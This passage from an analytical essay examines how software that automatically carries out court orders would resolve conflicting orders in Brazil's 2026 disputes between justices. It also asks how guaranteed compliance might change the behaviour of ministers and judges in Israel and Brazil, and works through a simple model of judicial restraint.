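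Treating every justice's order as the court's own, as Brazil's prosecutor general did in the dispute over X, wouldn't help, because Dino's and Fux's orders would then both count as the STF's. The conditional rule wouldn't help either, since reasonable lawyers could defend all three orders.

### The police chief who was out for a day

Mendonça and Dino had clashed earlier in the month over an official in the executive. On Tuesday 8 September Mendonça removed the head of the federal police, Andrei Rodrigues, and the force's intelligence director. Dino reinstated both men on Wednesday. Later that day Fachin granted a request from the government's lawyers and suspended both justices' orders, so Rodrigues and the intelligence director kept their jobs for the time being. Fachin also gave Rodrigues 48 hours to respond about intelligence reports that Mendonça had questioned, according to Exame's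 *Fachin suspende decisões de Mendonça e Dino e derruba afastamento de diretor-geral* (2026).

Fachin wrote that the conflict between the orders was itself harmful, whether or not Rodrigues deserved to be removed. He also conceded that it was "absolutely exceptional" for the court's president to suspend other justices' decisions.

Suppose software controlled who could sign orders and open files at the federal police. The every-order rule would require it to lock Rodrigues out on Tuesday. On Wednesday, it would have to decide whether Dino's order was enough to let him back in.

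### Three tie-breaks

A designer could have the system follow the latest order, follow the higher body's order, or change nothing until a panel of judges rules. The table applies each rule to the two disputes and to a hypothetical one about a prisoner. In the hypothetical, an STF justice orders a man's release at noon on Saturday, and at three o'clock a colleague of equal rank orders the prison to keep him. A panel will meet on Monday. The prison needs four hours to process a release.

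| Tie-break | The posts | The police chief | The invented prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest order | Down on Friday, up on Sunday, down on Monday; Tabet's returns on Wednesday | Out on Tuesday, back on Wednesday | Stays in prison until Monday |
| Higher body, if the STF outranks the TSE | Down on Friday, up on Sunday; no answer once Fux contradicts Dino | Out on Tuesday; no answer until Fachin steps in, and then only if the president outranks a justice | No answer |
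| Higher body, if the TSE has the last word on elections | Down from Friday; Tabet's returns on Wednesday | Same as above | No answer |
| No change until a panel rules | Up or down until Wednesday, depending on the starting point | In or out, depending on the starting point | Stays in prison until Monday |

Following the latest order always produces an answer, and the platforms apparently did this. Estado de Minas' *Fux dá 24h para redes removerem posts sobre Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that they had stopped removing posts after Dino's order. But the outcome can then depend on who obtains the last order before election day. According to Veja's *Embate entre STF e TSE no caso da Nossa Senhora expõe suspeitas*, the electoral court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, complained that unstable decisions encourage people to file in whichever court they expect to favour them.

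The rule that the higher body prevails works well when an appeal court overrules a trial judge. In these disputes, it would require the designers to decide a constitutional question on which Dino and Fux disagreed. They would also have to decide whether one STF justice outranks the full seven-member electoral court. Even a settled ranking of courts wouldn't determine which of two justices on the same court prevails.

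Waiting for a panel has the same weakness as the suspend-and-refer rule because the result depends on which state of affairs the system preserves. Fachin and Fux both issued provisional orders to stop a conflict between colleagues but chose different starting points. Fachin suspended both orders about the police chief, which restored the position before Mendonça acted. Fux suspended only Dino's order, which restored the position after Mendonça acted. If Fux had followed Fachin's approach, the posts would have stayed online until the electoral court voted.

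The designers also have to specify which panel's rulings the system obeys. A system that waited for the full STF to rule on the posts would have waited indefinitely, because Dino closed the matter first. The STF had only ten justices because of a vacancy, according to El País' *Choque institucional a días de votar en Brasil por una desinformación religiosa*, so even a hearing could have ended in a five-to-five tie and delayed a decision.

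### A deleted post and a released prisoner

No tie-break is best for every kind of order, so the choice should depend partly on which mistakes people can undo.

A platform can restore a hidden post in seconds if it has kept the post and recorded which order removed it, but it can't recover the readers the post lost while hidden. If a system had obeyed Fux at once, it would have hidden Tabet's post from Monday night until Wednesday night, two of the last five full days before the vote. Leaving a false post online can also do lasting damage, because some voters will believe it and never see the correction. The senator's lawyers argued that the rumour threatened the whole election, not only his candidacy.

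The number of posts makes mistakes harder to repair. According to Correio Braziliense's *Caso de Nossa Senhora Aparecida vai ao plenário do Supremo* (2026), Dino wrote that platforms had taken down thousands of posts, some by devotees of the saint, and that the uncertainty could lead to mass censorship around her feast day on 12 October. Band's *Mendonça manda X rever remoções de posts sobre Nossa Senhora Aparecida* reported that Mendonça himself told X to review its removals and to keep posts up in cases of doubt. Anyone restoring the posts would have to separate false claims about the senator from the prayers and jokes removed with them.

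Both mistakes can be much worse with a prisoner than with a post. If the prison wrongly holds the man until Monday, he loses two days that nobody can give back. If it wrongly releases him, the police may be able to arrest him again, but he may leave the country or threaten a witness first.

For a single weekend, keeping the prisoner in custody is probably the smaller risk unless he is ill or in danger there. That is no longer true if the panel takes three months, because the harm from holding him grows every day, while most of the escape risk arises as soon as he is released. A no-change rule for prisoners therefore needs a time limit, such as release after three days unless a panel has ruled. Legislators would have to choose the limit, because it sets how long the state may hold someone a judge has ordered it to free.

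Removing a police chief falls between the two. He can return to work the next day, and the state can pay any salary he missed. But his temporary replacement could close an investigation or transfer the officers working on it, and those decisions might be hard to reverse.

### When delay is disobedience

In the prisoner's case, the tie-breaks can keep him in prison only because the release takes four hours. A system that acted at once would release him just after noon, almost three hours before the second order was issued. It would have no conflict to resolve at that point, so he would go free under any of the three tie-breaks. The police would be looking for him by three o'clock.

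Slow paperwork gives other judges time to object, but it also lets officials defeat an order they dislike. A prison governor who invents forms to fill in until a friendlier judge intervenes has disobeyed the first judge, even if a panel later agrees with the second. But a four-hour delay would be ordinary processing if every release took that long. To tell obstruction from ordinary processing, a court would need a deadline in the order or a record of how long releases normally take.

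Fux's order gave the platforms 24 hours to comply. A platform that received it on Monday night would have had to act before knowing the outcome of the electoral court's vote, which ran until the end of Wednesday. If it had waited for the vote, it would have kept up Tabet's post, which the court decided not to remove, but also the other posts, which the court wanted removed. It would also have been disobeying Fux for about a day, which could have cost it 50,000 reais.

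In the police chief's case, the government's lawyers asked Fachin for a new decision instead of resisting the old one, and he answered the day after the removal. Crítica's *Fachin suspende decisões de Mendonça e Dino sobre diretor da PF* (2026) reported that the two police directors could then return to their posts under Fachin's order rather than Dino's. Software that had recorded Dino's order as the only reason for restoring Rodrigues's access would have locked him out again when Fachin suspended that order, even though Fachin wanted him to stay.

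A court-bound system could follow the government's example and send both orders to the court's president, asking which one to carry out. It could wait for a reply until the earliest deadline in either order. If the president hadn't replied by then, or if an order required immediate action, the system would need a tie-breaking rule that someone had chosen in advance.

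## How would guaranteed compliance change what ministers and judges do?

A minister who wants to defy a court needs officials who will go along with him. Software that always obeyed the court would take away that option, so ministers would have less to threaten judges with. Judges who no longer worried about defiance might also order more than they do now. The size of either change depends on how likely officials would be to defy the court without the software, which nobody knew in Israel in 2023.

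### Israel's security chiefs

If the government and the High Court had clashed, the heads of the army, the police, the Mossad (foreign intelligence) and the Shin Bet would have had to choose which to obey. In SpyTalk's *Netanyahu Says He May Ignore High Court*, Gilead Sher, a lawyer who helped organise the protests against the judicial overhaul, described this as deciding whether they served "the king, or the kingdom".

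The police commissioner, Kobi Shabtai, went furthest in public. The Jerusalem Post reported that in August 2023 someone asked him what the police would do if two branches of government disputed each other's authority over a matter the law did not clearly settle. JNS's *Israel Police will ‘side with law’ in constitutional crisis, says police chief* reports that he replied that the police had "only one compass", law and justice, and would act only according to the law while he was in command. Middle East Eye's *Israel* described him as the first security official to suggest publicly that he would side with the courts. But his answer did not mention the court, and the question had assumed that the law was unclear. His minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, responded that voters choose who sets policy and everyone should act on it. Shabtai's promise also covered only his time in command, which was due to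 end in January, about five months later.

David Barnea, the head of the Mossad, spoke only to his staff, on the day the Knesset passed the reasonableness amendment. According to All Israel News, he told them that he would be "on the right side" in a constitutional crisis, but that this was not the time. In SpyTalk's version, he said the right side "of history". A retired American diplomat took this, probably correctly, as a warning to Netanyahu, though Barnea doesn't mention the court in either version.

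Fabian reports in *IDF chief* that the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote to his troops that month about the damage to the army's unity and the effort to keep the army out of the debate. His letter contained no promise to obey either side. Ronen Bar, who led the Shin Bet, seems to have made no public commitment in 2023, although he later told the High Court that he had been expected to obey the prime minister in a crisis. Defence sources quoted by Bohbot in *Israeli security chiefs will eventually have to speak up, defense sources say* thought the chiefs were waiting for the right moment.

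Their silence may have been useful. Neither Netanyahu nor the judges could be sure of winning a confrontation, so both had a reason to avoid one. If a published software rule had settled the matter beforehand, one side would have known it would win.

Human executors can also resign. *I Can't Go On* (Hayman and Shelah, 2023) quotes a former head of the CIA who thought that an official asked to do something illegal should object forcefully and resign if that fails. A resignation warns the public, but it also lets the minister appoint a replacement, who may be more obliging. Estrin (2026) reports in *Netanyahu is accused of appointing loyalists to lead Israeli intelligences agencies* that by May 2026 critics were accusing Netanyahu of installing more obliging heads at both the Shin Bet and the Mossad. One critic, Noa Sattath, said the Shin Bet had argued for decades that a death penalty would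 incite more violence, and changed its position only after Netanyahu replaced its head. Sattath is an opponent, but her account describes an easy way to make an agency more compliant without changing its legal duties.

A court-bound system would be harder to replace in this way, provided that a law fixed its rule and the minister could not simply buy different software. It would also be less political than some of the people who carry out government orders. SpyTalk reported that about 10,000 reservists threatened to stop reporting for duty in protest at the overhaul, before any court had ruled on it. They were resisting a parliamentary majority on their own judgement, which software that refuses only when a court has given an order would not do.

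### Brazil's highway police

In Brazil, officials had already acted when the court intervened. On 30 October 2022, during the presidential runoff between Lula and Bolsonaro, the federal highway police were stopping buses. They checked 2,185 in the Northeast alone, according to Justice Ministry data cited in Congresso em Foco's *Silvinei Vasques, ex-diretor da PRF, é preso em operação*. Moraes ordered the police to stop at once and threatened to have their director, Silvinei Vasques, arrested if they didn't. Vasques had announced the day before that he was voting for Bolsonaro.

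Prosecutors later accused Silvinei Vasques of choosing places where roadblocks would hinder Lula's voters. His lawyer disputed this with figures from the electoral courts, according to Congresso em Foco's *Cármen Lúcia rebate advogado de ex-chefe da PRF* (2025). In December 2025 the STF's First Panel sentenced Vasques to 24 years and six months for crimes that included an attempted coup, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (2025). Moraes led the case and three colleagues voted with him. Matos's *Fuga frustrada de Silvinei Vasques acelera reação do STF* (2025) reported that Paraguayan authorities arrested Vasques later that month at Asunción's airport as he tried to board a flight to El Salvador.

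The highway police were also slow to carry out an order to clear the roads that protesters blocked after Bolsonaro lost. On the Monday after the vote there were at least 132 blockades in 20 states, and prosecutors gave the police 24 hours to explain the delay, according to Expresso Carioca's *Maioria do STF vota por manter ordem para PRF liberar rodovias* (2022). Bolsonaro's justice minister said the police had removed 192 blockades by Tuesday morning, so they were not simply refusing.

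Automation would have helped the court only a little here. A senator told a congressional inquiry that the highway police had spent 1.3 million reais on allowances for officers on election day, Congresso em Foco's *CPMI dos Atos Golpistas* reported. A payment system that obeyed courts could have frozen those allowances as soon as Moraes gave his order, but the officers were already at the roadside.

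The court relied instead on a threat against a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who called the prospect of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on officials. AI henchmen would not fear punishment, but a system built to obey courts would comply without that fear. Vasques's sentence came three years too late to affect the bus checks, though it may well influence the next police director. A system that obeys at once can prevent the harm, if a computer controls the action that causes it.

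### How judges respond to the risk of defiance

Hamilton found the weakness of courts reassuring, but he also thought judges needed protection from the stronger branches. That is part of his case in *The Federalist 78* for letting them stay in office permanently. In *The Federalist 81* he added that judges have no force to back up a seizure of power, and that the legislature can impeach them if they attempt one. A court-bound system leaves impeachment in place but weakens one of his reasons for giving judges such secure jobs.

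Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) models a court that knows a parliamentary majority would like to evade its ruling. The majority obeys if voters support the court and are likely to notice evasion. Judges therefore have more freedom when the court is popular and the issue is easy to follow, and more reason to give way when evasion would be hard to see.

In *The Value of Vagueness* (2008), Jeffrey Staton and Vanberg applied similar reasoning to the wording of judgments. A clear order makes defiance obvious, which puts pressure on officials to obey. But if they defy it anyway, everyone can see that the court has lost. A vague order hides the defeat, so a court that expects defiance may prefer one. Judges can also be vague simply because officials often know better than they do how to achieve a result.

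### A model with numbers

A much simpler model is enough to compare different executors. Suppose a court rules against the government when

v > q × c

Here v is the value the judges place on making the ruling, q is the chance that the government defies it, and c is what defiance would cost the court, mostly in lost authority. If v is 2 and c is 10, the court rules only when q is below 0.2. (This assumes that the judges value a ruling equally whether or not anyone obeys it. If a defied ruling were worth nothing to them, the limit would fall to about 0.17.)

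The chance of defiance, q, depends on the minister and his officials. Suppose he would try to defy the court half the time, and his officials would go along with him 30 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.15, and the court rules. If he replaces them with loyalists who would go along 80 per cent of the time, q rises to 0.4 and the court holds back. Outsiders see no defiance, because there is no ruling to defy. Executive-first software would always go along with him, so q would be 0.5. With software that obeys every court order, q is 0, and the court rules whenever v is above 0.

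But judges have other reasons for restraint. Parliament may override the ruling, change how judges get their jobs or impeach them, and the court may lose public support even if everyone obeys it. If r stands for the expected cost of all this, the court rules when

v > q × c + r

With c still at 10, the table shows how much judges must value a ruling before they will make it.

| Who carries out the ruling | No other restraints (r = 0) | Moderate restraints (r = 1) | Strong restraints (r = 3) |
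|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist officials (q = 0.4) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Independent officials (q = 0.15) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Court-bound system (q = 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For a ruling worth 2, replacing independent officials with a court-bound system changes the court's decision only in the middle column. The court would have ruled anyway with no other restraints, and it still doesn't rule when they are strong. A court facing loyalist officials gains more, because automation also lets it rule in the first column. The danger of overreach is greatest in the bottom left cell, where judges would make even a ruling they valued at 0.5.

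These numbers are invented, and v measures only how much the judges want to rule. A judge protecting a prisoner's medicine and a judge pursuing a grudge can both have a v of 2. The model can therefore show when fear of defiance would stop a court from ruling, but not whether it would be better for the court not to rule.

### What ministers would do instead

Removing the threat of defiance would have mattered in Israel mainly in 2026, when the cabinet's vote against the old broadcasting council had few consequences for ministers but left officials worrying about which side to follow. Officials would not have faced that choice if a register had been certain to record the council's decisions.

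Guaranteed compliance would have mattered less in Israel's 2023 crisis, where ministers' hints that they might defy the court did not stop eight justices from annulling the reasonableness amendment. In Brazil in 2024, there was no such threat for it to remove.

Governments can also evade court rulings without openly threatening to defy them. *Why Israel is heading to a constitutional crisis*, a 2024 press article, said the government had avoided carrying out several High Court rulings, without the public confrontation that many people had feared the year before. Vanberg's model would predict this kind of quiet evasion when voters aren't watching.

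Ministers who could no longer defy a court might put more effort into controlling it. *משבר חוקתי*, a review for the Israel Democracy Institute (Fuchs, Dagan and Benvenisti, 2025), describes a dispute in which Argentina's Supreme Court ordered the national government to restore money it had taken from the city of Buenos Aires. The country's president announced that he would not comply, but changed his mind within three days. A few days later he set out to have the court's president impeached, evidently because he thought punishing the judge was more practical than disobeying him. Parliament began the procedure but did not advance it.

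Poland's Law and Justice government went further and refused to recognise or publish a constitutional court ruling, saying that twelve judges had decided it when a new law, the subject of the ruling, required thirteen. An automated official gazette that obeyed the court would have published the ruling without the government's approval. But the party then took control of the court by appointing judges, and from then on the same gazette would have published the rulings of the party's own judges.

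In the table, a court with independent officials and moderate restraints makes only rulings worth more than 2.5. If automation removes the risk of defiance but provokes ministers into raising r from 1 to 3, that threshold rises to 3, and the court becomes more timid than before. Legislators who want a court-bound system to strengthen a court would therefore also need to protect its appointments, which is difficult in Israel, where a bare majority can rewrite the Basic Law on judges.

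### Whether judges would order more

The best evidence that fear of a crisis restrained the Israeli judges comes from the attempt to dismiss Bar in 2025. When the High Court froze the dismissal, it gave the government and the attorney general until 20 April to report whether they had agreed on a solution. INSS's *Insights on the High Court of Justice Interim Order Halting the Dismissal* took this as a sign that the judges hoped to avoid a constitutional crisis. But the order still restricted the prime minister, barring him from giving direct instructions to Bar's staff.

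Bar announced on 28 April that he would step down, and the government cancelled the dismissal. This removed the risk that the court would order him to stay and the government would refuse to work with him. The court still ruled against the government on 21 May (Cohen and Shany, 2025, *Israel's Shin Bet Saga, Continued*). The deputy president, Noam Sohlberg, thought the case had become redundant, according to JNS's *Israeli Supreme Court says firing of Shin Bet chief violated law*. The ruling fits the model well, although it also looks like a lack of restraint. The judges had looked for a compromise while the government might defy them, and they condemned the dismissal after that risk had passed.

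Alternatively, the judges may have wanted to settle the law before Netanyahu chose a successor, since they held that he had a conflict of interest. But he appointed David Zini despite the ruling and the attorney general's request to wait, as JPPI's *Netanyahu and High Court gamble with Israel’s future over Shin Bet head* noted.

Other Israeli decisions are just as hard to interpret. The judges avoided a clash by postponing the law on the prime minister's incapacity, but postponement was also a narrow remedy for a law passed to suit one man. In August 2024 Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich ordered daycare subsidies for the families of draft-age ultra-Orthodox men to continue, after a deputy attorney general had said there was no authority to pay them. Fuchs and colleagues report that after a High Court hearing, the funding continued by agreement until February 2025. The judges may have been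 avoiding a fight with the minister or giving parents time to find another nursery.

The wording of the conscription orders could likewise fit either explanation in *The Value of Vagueness*. An order to draw up an "effective policy" is hard to defy openly, and the judges also thought that choosing the policy was the government's job. Guaranteed compliance would make their orders clearer if the judges were vague because they feared defiance, but it might change nothing if they were vague out of respect for ministers.

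When ministers defied the court in 2026, the judges became bolder. Less than three months after the cabinet voted on the broadcasting council, they issued the order on the public broadcaster that took effect without Karhi's signature. In the model's terms, they had found a way to reduce q to almost zero on their own, though they used it narrowly.

A friendly government can't have made Moraes bold, because in October 2022 he threatened to arrest a police chief under a president who was hostile to him. His 2024 orders still seem to fit the fear of overreach, since he could rely on Anatel and the orders reached VPN users, app stores and the customers of a different company. But he also became harsher when X defied him, the opposite of what the model predicts. Perhaps he thought that ignoring defiance would hurt the court more than provoking it, in which case c would be the harm from staying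 silent.

Moraes also did not need the prospect of defiance to suspend the instructions to Apple and Google or narrow the VPN fine. Whatever led him to reconsider belongs in r, and it would still exist if software carried out every order, but reconsidering would help less if the software had already acted.

Judges could also overreach by accident. Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that legislators count on officials to overlook minor offences. Judges may similarly count on officials to query a broad order before anyone gets hurt. The Lawfare agenda includes the question of when this kind of friction is essential to liberty. With a court-bound system, judges would have to create some of the friction themselves, by writing narrower orders or allowing time for objections.

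Judges might also come to prefer orders that software can carry out. If freezing a bank account is certain to work and an arrest depends on the police, a judge has a reason to freeze the account even when an arrest would be fairer. The Israeli court put increasing weight on benefits and discounts while the police made few arrests, although officials, not software, carried out both.

### Reporting defiance without preventing it

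Vanberg's argument suggests a weaker design, in which the system would follow the minister but immediately notify the court and the public that it was violating a court order. The Lawfare agenda raises a similar possibility for Congress, that executive AI could report abuses automatically. A minister who knew that every act of evasion would appear in a public log would probably evade orders less often, at least where voters support the court.

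In the model, such a log might reduce q from 0.4 to 0.1. With no other restraints, the court would then make the ruling worth 2 but not the one worth 0.5. The remaining fear of defiance would discourage trivial or reckless orders. But a log wouldn't deter a minister who doesn't mind being seen to defy the court. Karhi announced his refusal to the press, so a log would have revealed nothing new. It also wouldn't help a prisoner whose medicine stops while the public is finding out.

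### Why two cases cannot settle it

Both effects are plausible, but the two disputes can't show which is larger, because neither country offers a before-and-after comparison and the two differ in too many other ways. If Brazil's court is bolder, the reason might be a friendly executive, the written constitution, the court's habit of letting justices act alone, or Moraes himself.

Restraint is also hard to observe. A judgment a court never gave leaves no record, and judges rarely write that they held back out of fear of a minister. When they do compromise, there is usually a respectable legal reason as well. Looking at famous disputes makes restraint even harder to see, because in those disputes at least one side decided not to hold back.

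A better test would use many ordinary cases. Researchers could compare similar courts before and after a government automated one kind of order, and check whether judges issued more such orders, wrote them more broadly, or had more of them overturned on appeal. Brazil's electronic system for freezing bank accounts might offer some data, but banks were probably obeying most orders already, so the results would show the effect of speed more than that of removing defiance. A ministry that had often ignored the courts and then lost the ability to do so would be more useful to study.
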